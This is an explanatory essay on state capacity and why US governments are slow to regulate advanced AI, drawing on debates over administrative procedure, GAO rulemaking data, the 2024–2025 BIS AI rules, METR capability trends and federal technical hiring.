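# Process, discretion and state capacity: how governments could act quickly on advanced AI

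## What state capacity is, and three views of what slows governments

State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals, such as collecting a tax, running a vaccination campaign, or writing and enforcing a rule for a new technology. Advanced artificial intelligence has made the subject more pressing because the technology changes within months, while a binding regulation can take years. People who agree that governments are too slow for it disagree about why. Some blame procedure and want officials to have more freedom to decide. Some defend procedure as the public's protection against abuse. Others think governments have lost the people and skills they would need to act, however strict the rules are.

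If a town council promises to empty every bin once a week and does so, the town has state capacity, at least in this field. Process (or procedure) means the steps that law or internal rules require before officials may act. To buy a new lorry, for example, the waste department may have to advertise the contract, wait for bids, score them in writing and hear the losers' appeals. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case on judgment, within limits set by law. It lets a supervisor send an extra lorry to a street where bags have piled up after a holiday. CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a research summary from Stanford University, uses the same example and points out that a department with a very free hand may collect on unpredictable days. Sclerosis is the loss of the ability to act or change course because procedures have accumulated and absorbed staff time and skill. The town would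 have sclerosis if its route planners had left, worn out by paperwork, and the remaining staff knew the forms better than the streets. Scrapping the forms would not then restore weekly collection, because the department would lack the skill to run it.

### Process as protection

Real governments have heavier procedures than the town. In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama points out that US federal officials buy both office furniture and F-35 fighter jets under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which is hundreds of pages long. Some of its rules followed corruption scandals, and others are meant to steer contracts towards small, women-owned and minority-owned firms. The case for procedure starts from the fact that many steps were added after somebody misused a power, to make the misuse harder to repeat.

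Procedure is also defended as a way to make the power of unelected officials legitimate. An American agency often writes binding rules, prosecutes those who break them and judges the resulting disputes, work that the Constitution splits among three branches of government. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before issuing the final version, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson has argued that this process can help people see the resulting rule as democratic. Louis Jaffe wrote in 1965 that administrative power could not be seen as legitimate unless courts were available to review it. In *The Procedure Fetish*, Bagley (2019) collects these defences before attacking them, but he grants that people whose own rights are at stake may think better of an agency that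 has followed formal steps.

Procedure is also supposed to prevent favouritism. Scholars call it capture when a small, well-organised group bends an agency's decisions at the expense of the wider public. Open records let the losing side see who asked for what, and a duty to give reasons makes favours harder to justify. In 1983 the US Supreme Court enforced that duty against the federal car-safety agency, which had abandoned a crash-protection rule without considering whether to require airbags. In the early years of the first Trump administration, courts repeatedly rebuked agencies that had suspended Obama-era rules without following the required steps. Defenders of procedure can also point to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. According to Fukuyama, its work in 2025 led to the arbitrary firing of thousands of civil servants.

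### Bagley's case against procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, names his main target as "my friends on the left" in Notice & Comment's *The Procedure Fetish*, a blog summary of the article. Republican bills would add hearings, cost studies and court review to the making of major rules, and Democrats object that these additions would stop agencies from protecting anybody. Bagley asks why, if that is so, Democrats do not try to remove some of the existing steps.

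His complaint covers only the steps that the law requires of an agency whether or not they do any good. If many of those steps were removed, Congress, the president and the agency's own internal rules would still restrain officials. He treats the right amount of procedure as a trade-off between efficiency, legal rights and accountability, and admits that there is little good evidence on it. American law has nonetheless kept adding procedure. The 1946 act required only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis. By the 1970s, courts expected agencies to disclose their evidence and answer every comment that a judge might later think vital. President Reagan then required major rules to be approved by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), and Congress required further analyses in the 1990s.

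Each procedural step takes staff away from the agency's main work, and steps that look reasonable one at a time add up. They also pass through the same few overworked managers, so even a small step can hold up a rule. Delay gives opponents time to lobby or to wait for the next election. Courts and OIRA can then stop a rule altogether. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. When Bagley wrote, OIRA had about four dozen employees reviewing between 415 and 831 significant actions a year, and a former official reported that some rules had sat there for years. Agencies anticipate these obstacles, so they spend effort protecting rules against lawsuits and soften or drop the rules most likely to provoke one.

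A president who wants to repeal rules must follow the same steps as one who wants to write them, so these steps could still be neutral between parties. Bagley thinks they favour those who want less government, because of the details of American law. Agencies can expect lawsuits when they act but usually not when they do nothing, because under a 1985 Supreme Court decision they do not have to justify declining to enforce a statute. An unfriendly administration can therefore gut a rule by not enforcing it. In 2007 the Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) reasons for refusing a petition to regulate greenhouse gases, but the agency had no deadline for a new answer, and the Bush administration delayed until its term ended. Firms that must pay to comply can readily show the concrete injury a lawsuit requires, but the people a rule would protect often cannot. One court dismissed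 a challenge to a weak vehicle-safety standard because it found the added risk to drivers too speculative. Bagley lists artificial intelligence, drones and driverless cars among the developments that a state biased towards inaction will respond to too late.

He argues that the procedures usually defended as protection against capture make it easier. Everyone has the same right to comment, request records or sue, but doing so takes money and expertise, which organised industries have and the general public mostly lacks. An agency has to answer nearly all substantive comments because it cannot tell which ones a court will consider vital. Nothing limits what people may submit, so firms can send thousands of technical pages that exhaust the agency and leave poorer groups unable to keep up. The agency then gives the most weight to whoever can credibly threaten to sue. Jason and Susan Yackee studied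 forty rules at four agencies and found that business sent nine times as many comments as public interest groups, and that final rules moved towards what business wanted. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues looked at ninety EPA rules on toxic air emissions. Industry sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent, and rules that drew more comments were more likely to be weakened.

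These figures show that business wins inside the process, but not that it would win less without one, and some of the evidence Bagley cites suggests the opposite. In those same EPA rulemakings, industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with the agency as public interest groups did before the proposal came out, but only about 20 times as many formal comments afterwards. The gap was smaller still in court, though the cases are not strictly comparable. Regulated firms and their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 challenges to agency rules in the Washington, D.C. federal courts in 2015 and 2016, and public interest groups took part in 30. Bagley blames the early lobbying partly on the courts, which may strike down a final rule that strays too far from its proposal and so give lobbyists a reason to focus on the proposal. That is plausible, but if an agency had no formal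 steps, all its rulemaking would resemble the pre-proposal stage, where industry's advantage was largest.

His argument about legitimacy relies on examples of agencies that are largely free of these procedures. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without notice and comment or White House review, and in a 2018 survey 63 per cent of Americans viewed it favourably and 19 per cent unfavourably. The armed forces also have wide exemptions, and public confidence in them is high. These comparisons prove little, since the Fed and the armed forces differ from the EPA in much more than procedure.

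The history of one water rule is better evidence. After two defeats in the Supreme Court, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers set out to define which wetlands the Clean Water Act covers. They answered more than a million comments and reviewed 1,200 scientific studies. Most people who commented on wetlands near rivers called the proposed wording vague, and the most common request was for a clear line, so the final 2015 rule included one. A group of states promptly sued, arguing that the final rule departed too far from the proposal, though many of them had asked for such a line. An appeals court suspended the rule nationwide. The Trump administration also suspended it, then lost in court for skipping notice and comment. By 2019, more than seventeen years after the Supreme Court first found the older rules defective, the new rule applied in about half the states and older rules of doubtful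 legality applied in the rest. Bagley concludes that lawmakers should be suspicious of new procedures and review the old ones with a view to cutting them.

### Replies, and the trouble with courts

Jeffrey Pojanowski, who reviewed Bagley's article for Jotwell in August 2019, found it sharp enough to change how he teaches the subject. He predicted an odd alliance against it between opponents of big government, who may want to keep judge-made procedures because they slow agencies down, and liberal scholars who believe in those procedures. He was also more open than Bagley to requiring Congress to approve major regulations, which would add a step but put it in the hands of elected officials. Kovacs's *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (2019) agreed with Bagley's attack and added what she thought it lacked, an account of which procedures bind agencies today. She argued that agencies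 are bound by the text of the 1946 act, which is much sparer than what courts have built on it. Scholars also dispute, using separate data, whether all this procedure has slowed American rulemaking, a claim known as ossification.

None of that explains why Americans keep choosing procedure. Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes, two political scientists, address this in an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. They blame litigation, which they trace to the lack of anyone whom the parties trust to decide. Their example, from the work of Robert Kagan, is the dredging of Oakland's harbour. Congress authorised the project in 1986, but people disagreed over where to dump the mud. The first plan was to dump it in San Francisco Bay. After objections the port chose a site off the coast, and an environmental group sued. The port and the federal agencies settled on another site ten miles out,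 and a fishing group sued. That suit failed, but another group stopped the work in a state court on a different legal theory. The port turned to the river delta inland, and a water agency sued. In 1992 the port got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in San Francisco Bay, and it finished the work in 1995. No proceeding in those nine years found any of the plans environmentally dangerous.

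Kagan calls this system adversarial legalism, in which the people a decision affects drive policy by suing and no body has the last word. In much of Western Europe, national associations of business and labour negotiate with the government, and parliament ratifies the bargain. In the United States, a compromise does not bind the groups that dislike it. If Burke and Barnes are right, an agency could still be sued after half its checklist was removed, and barring those suits would require an authority that Americans accept.

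Bagley also traces hostility to agencies to distrust of state power. He expects people to trust agencies once they work promptly and well, but Burke and Barnes doubt that the public will let agencies work that way until it trusts them. Other countries may offer a middle course. *Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a 2023 article by Katherine Bersch and Fukuyama, notes that some democracies require fewer steps before agencies make decisions and review those decisions more strongly afterwards.

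### Sclerosis, and Fukuyama's model of autonomy

The sclerosis view rejects an assumption shared by the positions described so far, that officials could act well if the rules let them. On this view, years of accumulated process use up the time of skilled staff, drive some of them out and promote the people who are best at compliance. A government in that condition can neither apply strict rules intelligently nor be trusted with loose ones, so choosing between strict and loose rules does not address the problem.

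Jennifer Pahlka, who has spent years on the US government's technology problems, takes a similar view in a panel discussion that Statecraft published. She thinks capacity depends on getting the right people, focusing them on the right things and burdening them less. She also describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which flexible guidance turns into requirements as it moves down an agency.

Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) provides a diagram on which all three positions can be placed. It rates an agency on two scales, capacity and autonomy. Capacity, in his narrower sense, is the agency's resources and the professionalism of its staff. Autonomy is the room that political leaders leave officials to decide how to do the job, and it is greater when instructions are fewer and more general. At a given level of capacity, the quality of government first rises with autonomy and then falls. Officials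 with no autonomy follow detailed rules even where the rules make no sense. Officials with complete autonomy choose their own goals, as the German military did before the First World War and the Japanese military before the Second, when they took over foreign policy from the politicians.

The best amount of autonomy depends on capacity. In an agency full of incompetent, self-dealing appointees, strict rules limit the damage and the best amount of autonomy is small. Well-trained professionals follow norms they learned in training without outside enforcement, and for them the same rules mostly waste good judgment. Let Q(A, C) be the quality of government, where A is autonomy and C is capacity. For each C there is a best value A*(C), which rises as C rises. Fukuyama would raise C everywhere, but that is slow, so in the meantime he would move A towards A*(C). In 2013 he took this to mean fewer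 rules for the United States and more for Nigeria and China. He thought India needed tighter rules for the agency that auctioned radio spectrum, which had just had a scandal, and fewer conflicting orders for Hyderabad's water authority.

On this diagram, the disagreement over procedure is partly about which kind of agency each side has in mind. Defenders of process are right about an agency with more freedom than its staff can handle. Bagley's complaint fits an agency whose skilled staff have less freedom than A*. Sclerosis changes C itself. If process drives out skilled staff, both C and A* fall, and the degree of freedom that suited the agency twenty years ago is now too much. If reformers then cut the rules, mistakes and favouritism follow, the public demands new rules, and more good people leave. Fukuyama does not describe this loop, since he treats capacity as hard to change in the short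 run, but it follows from his model once process can affect capacity.

Fukuyama's definition of state capacity has changed. In 2013 he refused to measure the quality of a state by its results, because results depend on the surrounding society as well as on officials. In his later essay on American government, he defines state capacity as the ability to accomplish the tasks that the people set, and on that definition layers of procedure lower capacity almost automatically. A government whose able staff are held back by rules would then count as low in capacity, and so would one whose able staff have left, yet under the model the first should get more freedom and the second less. Confusion of this kind is common. Queiroz Cunha and Lodge (2025) observe in *Contesting regulatory capacity* that people agree on the importance of regulatory capacity more readily than on what it is. Other scholars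 objected to the 2013 paper on different grounds. Washington Monthly's *fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013) reported mostly critical comments, several of which faulted the paper for focusing on governments and neglecting governance by private actors.

Bersch and Fukuyama later tested the model in Brazil, where some federal agencies are highly professional and others are not. *Calibrating autonomy* (2025) combines a survey of more than 3,200 public servants with records on about 325,000, and separates autonomy into independence from politicians and discretion under the rules. Officials who felt more independent rated the quality of government more highly, and the relationship was linear. Discretion followed the upside-down U. Too little and too much were both associated with lower ratings, and too much looked worst where capacity was low. CDDRL reports that the results held after controls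 for party membership, type of appointment and agency budget. The support is still modest because the same people reported both their freedom and the quality of the work, so a contented official would score high on both.

### Disagreement as a rival explanation

Governments may also be slow because people want different things. Martin Shapiro, whose work Burke and Barnes draw on, argued that disputes over agency decisions mix scientific questions with questions no expert can settle, such as how much saving a life is worth. Elected leaders pass their disagreements on to officials as contradictory orders. Fukuyama thinks Amtrak, the US passenger railway, could be efficient and profitable if Congress did not also insist that it serve little-used rural stops.

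The economist Samuel Hammond, Pahlka's partner on the Statecraft panel, argues that procedure accumulates because Democrats and Republicans each fear the other party's next president and want limits on the executive. If that fully explains it, streamlining only moves the dispute elsewhere. The people who sued over the wetlands rule objected to its substance, and without a procedural flaw to attack they would have looked for other grounds to challenge it.

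Disagreement cannot fully explain delay, though, because people disagree everywhere and some places still decide. Hammond gives the example of Ontario, where a provincial land tribunal can override local decisions on what gets built. How long a dispute lasts depends on whether anyone has the authority to end it and how many more chances the rules give the losing side to contest the decision. A procedure that takes years even when nearly everyone wants the outcome also causes delay by itself.

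Most real delays mix these causes. Four questions help to separate them, whether the case is a federal regulation, a vaccine contract or an order against an AI company:

1. How long did it take, from the decision to act until the action had some effect?
2. What held it up: a required step, missing legal authority, missing people or money, or political disagreement?
3. What check on power remained, and could it have stopped a bad decision in time?
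4. Did the result last, or did a court or the next government undo it?

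## How long a US federal rule takes to make

Writers on AI policy sometimes say that a US federal rule takes an average of four years to make. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) uses this figure to warn that public consultation could kill a government's own AI project, because the technology would be out of date within four months. The figure comes from a study of sixteen rules by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Following one of those rules from start to finish shows what takes so long.

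### One rule, step by step

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a little over ten years to make its rule setting manufacturing standards for dietary supplements such as vitamins and herbal pills. Only one rule in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) took longer, but the FDA's rule went through the usual steps.

An agency can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the power, so its lawyers first look for a statute that grants it. The FDA had one from 1994. An agency without one must wait for Congress to pass one, which can take years, or stretch an old law and risk losing in court. That risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

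In the drafting stage that follows, staff gather evidence and write a concept paper, and managers decide whether to continue. The EPA counts 14 internal milestones before it can publish a non-routine proposal, and four or five more afterwards. The FDA took about six years from starting work on a supplements proposal to publishing it.

During drafting, the agency also analyses the rule's likely effects. A 1993 executive order requires an estimate of costs and benefits for significant rules, and a fuller analysis for those that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Other laws require the agency to consider the effect on small businesses and to get White House approval before it collects information from the public. GAO found 17 such laws and orders that regularly applied to major rules, though most rules triggered only a handful. Officials told GAO that the small-business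 and paperwork laws took the most effort. None of the agencies could say how many staff hours a rule had used, so nobody can calculate how much delay each requirement causes.

The draft then goes to OIRA, the White House review office, which checks it against the president's priorities and other agencies' plans. OIRA generally has 90 days, and it reviews a significant rule twice, before the proposal and before the final version. Reviews can take longer, and the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* mentions a worker-safety rule that stayed at OIRA for three years. OIRA reviewed 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, and 10 changed as a result, five of them in the binding text. The change to the supplements rule cut the time that manufacturers must keep reserve samples from three years to two.

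Once the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, anyone may comment. The 1993 order recommends a comment period of at least 60 days, though some agencies allow 30. The agency must then answer the substantive comments, revise the rule and send it back to OIRA. Courts may reject a final rule that strays too far from its proposal, so the agency must either publish a new proposal or give up any large change. The FDA took another four years and three months to go from proposal to final rule.

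A major rule normally takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, which gives Congress a chance to overturn it. Opponents can also sue, arguing that the agency lacked authority, skipped a step or reasoned badly. Some statutes give them only 60 days to file, but the general limit is six years. A case often lasts a year or more, and judges may suspend the rule in the meantime.

### The sixteen rules behind the four-year average

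GAO chose its sixteen rules at random from significant rules completed between January 2006 and May 2008, taking four each from the FDA, the EPA, the Department of Transportation and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The averages, in years, are as follows.

| Agency | Start of work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
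| Transportation | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| EPA | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| FDA | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| All sixteen rules | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

GAO warned that neither the agencies nor the rules were representative. The starting dates are the agencies' best guesses. GAO sampled only finished rules, so it left out those that agencies abandoned. Two FDA rules, on supplements and on the labels that doctors read, took more than ten years each, and without them the average falls to about 3.2 years. Size did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, since some smaller rules took as long as major ones.

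The SEC's four rules may have been quick because OIRA did not review SEC rules at the time, or because they were narrow, on subjects such as sending shareholders their voting papers over the internet. The comparison is weak evidence that avoiding OIRA review speeds up rulemaking. In February 2025 President Trump extended White House review to the SEC and other independent agencies.

Pahlka described the four years as the time needed for "just one step" of approving an AI system. In GAO's sample, though, more than half of that time passed before the public saw a proposal. The time from the proposal's publication to the final rule averaged about 1.6 years, which is a closer match for a consultation. Her worry still holds, since 1.6 years is also far longer than the four months she gives for the technology.

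Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study of economically significant rules by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The rules took an average of about two and a half years, counted from when an agency first listed the rule in the government's published agenda. EPA rules took almost four years, and rules for which the agency had asked for public views before drafting a proposal took more than four. Agencies may ask for early views because a rule is already contentious, so the extra step may not be what slows those rules.

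Rules for new technologies are not always slow to make. In GAO's sample, the Federal Aviation Administration wrote requirements for private human space flight in under two years. Congress had ordered that rule in 2004 and set a deadline. GAO's interviews suggest that rules with deadlines tend to move faster.

### Has procedure slowed rulemaking down?

The ossification debate is about whether added procedure has made these times longer. Donald Elliott coined the term at a Duke Law School conference in 1990, and McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, made the best-known case that rulemaking had ossified. He argued that it had become so heavy with analysis and outside review that agencies were looking for ways round it that involved the public less. In the early 1960s the Federal Trade Commission had taken one to two years to turn a proposal into a final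 rule, and McGarity feared that five years was becoming normal. He did not want to abolish public comment, and in later Senate testimony he praised the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act for letting affected people take part directly and for making agencies explain themselves.

Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, whose count of business comments Bagley uses to argue against procedure, doubted that rulemaking had slowed and tested the claim. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covers every active rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and concludes that the evidence largely contradicts it. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and some procedural requirements were associated with faster completion. But the slowdown supposedly began in the 1970s, and data that start in 1983 cannot show whether rules were made faster before then.

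Yackee and Yackee's next study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), went back to 1950 and covered 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from the Department of the Interior, which manages parks, wildlife and federal land. It compared proposals made up to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990. The department completed about the same share of its proposals in both periods, 89 per cent and 88 per cent, and its yearly output rose by more than half, but rules took longer to finalise. About 80 per cent of the earlier proposals became final within 200 days, compared with about 40 per cent of the later ones. Reaching 90 per cent took roughly one year before 1976 and two years afterwards.

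They accepted that rulemaking had slowed but denied that it had become too slow. They argued that a system that finishes most rules within a year is not seriously ossified by McGarity's own standard. They also traced some changes in output to factors that had little to do with procedure. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170 per cent, largely because Congress had passed the Endangered Species Act. The Bureau of Indian Affairs and the National Park Service made fewer rules as their budgets shrank. This fits the view that funding and political demand affect rulemaking, as procedural requirements do.

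Richard Pierce, a law professor who had long accepted the thesis, replied in the same journal with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce 2012). He said that supporters had described the thesis too broadly. They meant controversial, high-stakes rules, of which the White House counts about a hundred a year, while most rules are routine and go through easily. He also objected that the Yackees counted time only from the publication of a proposed rule. Wagner's study of the EPA's toxic-air rules, which was more detailed than theirs could be, found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it, and many of those rules kept changing for years once they were final. Applying that ratio to Interior's rules, Pierce estimated that most took six to eight years in total.

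That estimate is weak, because nothing suggests that Interior spends as long preparing a rule on hunting or grazing as the EPA does on industrial chemicals. His main point is stronger. The Yackees' data mix routine rules with contested ones, and the Yackees acknowledged that they could not observe rules that an agency never proposed because it expected a fight. Pierce suggested using the deadlines that Congress sets to judge whether rulemaking is too slow. One study found that the EPA had met 17 per cent of 328 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. Agencies could miss deadlines because of procedure, but also because Congress had set too many deadlines or funded too few staff.

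Pierce admitted that nobody had measured the full time and cost of high-stakes rules in a large sample. Earlier statistical work had also found weaker effects than the anecdotes suggested. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong studied 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 state agency heads and also found that agencies were issuing plenty of rules, though the survey relied on agencies' own reports.

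Procedure has probably not stopped agencies from making rules in general, but it may well have slowed the contested ones. A binding rule on frontier AI would almost certainly be contested.

### Lawful shortcuts

The 1946 act lets agencies skip the proposal and comments if they have "good cause" to find those steps impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They must publish their reasons, and courts read the exception narrowly, so an agency usually cannot rely on an emergency caused by its own delay. In November 2021 the federal health department used the exception to require Covid vaccination for staff at hospitals that take Medicare and Medicaid money. Two months later the Supreme Court let the rule take effect and accepted the approach of winter as a good enough reason for acting quickly.

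Agencies often use good cause to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency invites comments and considers changes. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) found that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. In a sample of 123 of these rules, agencies asked for comments on 77 after issuing them, but never responded to the comments on 26 of those. Agencies had less reason to heed objections once a rule was in force.

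When an agency expects no objections to a change, it can issue a direct final rule and withdraw it if someone objects. One such FDA rule in GAO's earlier sample took eleven months. Guidance, which explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers, can be faster still, and the agency may publish it without taking comments. But companies are free to ignore guidance, and courts strike it down when an agency treats it as binding.

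The act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions. A 2018 law gives export controls a wider exemption, removing both the duty to take comments and the usual right to challenge a decision in court under the 1946 act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore publish an export rule and bring it into force the same day. It can also act on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter. The remaining checks are mostly political, though a company may still be able to bring constitutional claims.

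Agencies can take public comments even when the law exempts them from doing so. The Interior Department was legally free to skip comments on most of its rules because they concerned public property, but from 1958 it chose to take them anyway. In the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve looked for old statutes that gave them emergency powers without required procedures or court review. Having these laws already in place let them move quickly, and Pierce thinks the rescue would have failed without those powers.

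### Two AI rules that did not last

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government, and gave the department 90 days to start. It ran a pilot survey in early 2024, but a lasting requirement needed a rule. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that BIS relied for legal authority on the president's order and the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry.

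The proposal would have covered training runs of more than 10^26 computing operations, along with very large computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies above the thresholds would have told BIS each quarter what they planned to do over the next six months, and BIS would then have sent them questions.

Comments closed on 11 October. BIS had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order, and the proposal went no further. No court had ruled against it. It ended because the required steps and BIS's drafting time carried the work past an election that changed the administration. BIS had 131 days between publishing the proposal and the inauguration. Apart from the FDA's direct final rule, the fastest rules in GAO's sample took about five months to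 go from proposal to final rule, so BIS would have missed the inauguration even at that pace.

The AI diffusion rule avoided this problem by using the export-control exemption. BIS issued it as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, and it took effect that day. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and comments were open until the same date. The rule would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies received broad exceptions, China and other countries under arms embargoes faced near-certain refusal, and most of the rest faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models.

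Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, immediately attacked the rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

Skipping the comment stage made the rule quick to issue and also quick to withdraw, because the exemption covers repeal. If BIS had used the normal process, the new administration would have needed notice and comment to repeal the rule, although it could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime. Earlier consultation might have revealed the allies' objections while BIS could still address them. It would not have changed the new president's mind, and would probably have delayed the rule until after the inauguration, as happened to the reporting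 proposal.

### What a delay means if AI keeps its current pace

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If H is today's horizon, the horizon after t months would be H × 2^(t/3.6). METR's original estimate in 2025 was a doubling about every seven months, and the table shows how much the projected horizon depends on the doubling rate.

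| Delay | Comparable stage or total | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A short comment period | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | One White House review | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | A fast SEC rule | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2.5 years | Public Citizen's average | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| 4 years | GAO's average | 10,000-fold | 120-fold |

The four-year row is arithmetic, not a forecast. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Ten thousand times that is about 270,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person, and nobody has tasks that long to test a model on. Even the shorter measurements are uncertain, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

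The rate may also change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once AI companies were spending much of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The November estimate still works out to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

Performance in ordinary work also lags behind the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such figures with METR's and argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. If so, forecasts based on the tests would be too high, although OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months.

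Rules also become obsolete at different speeds as time horizons lengthen. A duty to report safety tests on each new model would still make sense if models could do ten times as much. The threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated sooner, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model below the threshold could soon do what only models above it could do when BIS chose the number.

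## Hiring technical experts into the US government

A government that sets a threshold of 10^26 operations needs staff who can tell when that number is out of date. The Commerce Department unit that tests AI models needs people with the same skills. Agencies have long struggled to find them. GAO's *Recent Federal Workforce Changes at OPM* (2026) notes that skills gaps in the federal workforce have been on the auditors' high-risk list since 2001. Private firms usually pay more, which explains part of the difficulty. Jennifer Pahlka attributes another part to screening that rejects capable applicants.

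### How a flexible law becomes a checklist

Pahlka illustrates her "cascade of rigidity" with the Federal Information Security Management Act, which governs how agencies protect their computer systems. The act gives them a menu of about 300 security measures, known as controls, and a competent team is supposed to choose, implement and test the ones that suit its system.

Before the system can go live, though, officials at several levels must sign off on it, even if it is only a simple website. Usually only the people who built it know which controls matter. Their immediate boss may trust them, but the officials further up have probably never met them and may see the request weeks later. Each official must accept responsibility for a technical choice they cannot check. Written guidance also passes down through several levels, with departments, agencies and divisions each issuing a slightly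 more specific version.

Compliance officers then push teams to implement all 300 controls, because they can be blamed for a breach but not for lost months. If a team leaves out 35 controls that have nothing to do with its system and hackers break in by some other route, the officer who approved the plan will still have to explain why the agency skimped. Everyone in the chain must agree before a team can skip anything, so one objection restores the full list. Teams therefore routinely implement every control, which can add months or years to a project and leaves less time for testing. Pahlka thinks government systems are less secure as a result. A full checklist may still suit a weak team that would choose badly, and Fukuyama's model also recommends strict rules for such teams, but the cascade imposes it on strong teams too.

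The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace political patronage with hiring on merit. Agencies then had to show that their choices were unbiased. The safest way was to let only personnel specialists read applications and to keep experts such as engineers or nurses out until the last stage, in case they favoured somebody. The merit principles do not require this, but it became so common that many officials believe the law forbids data scientists from assessing applicants for data science jobs.

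In 2017 the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists at the Pentagon, held a contest to find security flaws in its software. Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers, and the team encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer rejected him in the first round, seeing no connection between the programming tools on his CV, such as Angular and MongoDB, and the wide knowledge of "computer requirements and techniques" that the job description asked for. When the team asked the personnel office to talk to him, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials intervened several times. Pahlka remarks that rules meant to stop people getting jobs through connections had made connections the only way to get hired.

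Pahlka was writing in September 2024, when agencies were turning President Biden's order on AI into rules, and she expected the same thing to happen again. An official in charge of a health-data programme had already told researchers that some contributors could not use "algorithms", a word that covers nearly everything a computer does. The agency eventually resolved this. Biden's order also seemed to let people opt out of any government use of AI, although the Postal Service has used machines to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Pahlka compares the constant adjustment of such rules to improving the safety features of cars without teaching anyone to drive.

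### Letting experts judge experts

Cable's rejection could have been one officer's mistake, and Pahlka does not count how often such rejections happen. An experiment provides better evidence on whether agencies can screen applicants well without Congress changing the law. In January 2019 the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, tried to do this under existing law.

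In the hiring method described in the U.S. Digital Service's *SMEQA initial pilots final report*, experts in the job work with personnel specialists to decide what a new employee must be able to do from the first day. The experts then read the applications and interview candidates by phone. Personnel staff confirm who is formally eligible and apply the legal preference for military veterans only after the interviews. The team expected this to give managers better lists of candidates and lead them to hire more people from those lists. According to the report, the tests showed that agencies can greatly improve their hiring under current rules.

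In a later round, nine agencies shared 16 vacancies and 20 experts, who assessed 844 applicants and found 44 qualified, according to GovLoop, a website for public servants. Agencies selected 18 people, and 14 had accepted when GovLoop reported the results. At the Interior Department, reformed hiring cut the average time for selection from 45 days to 16, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*.

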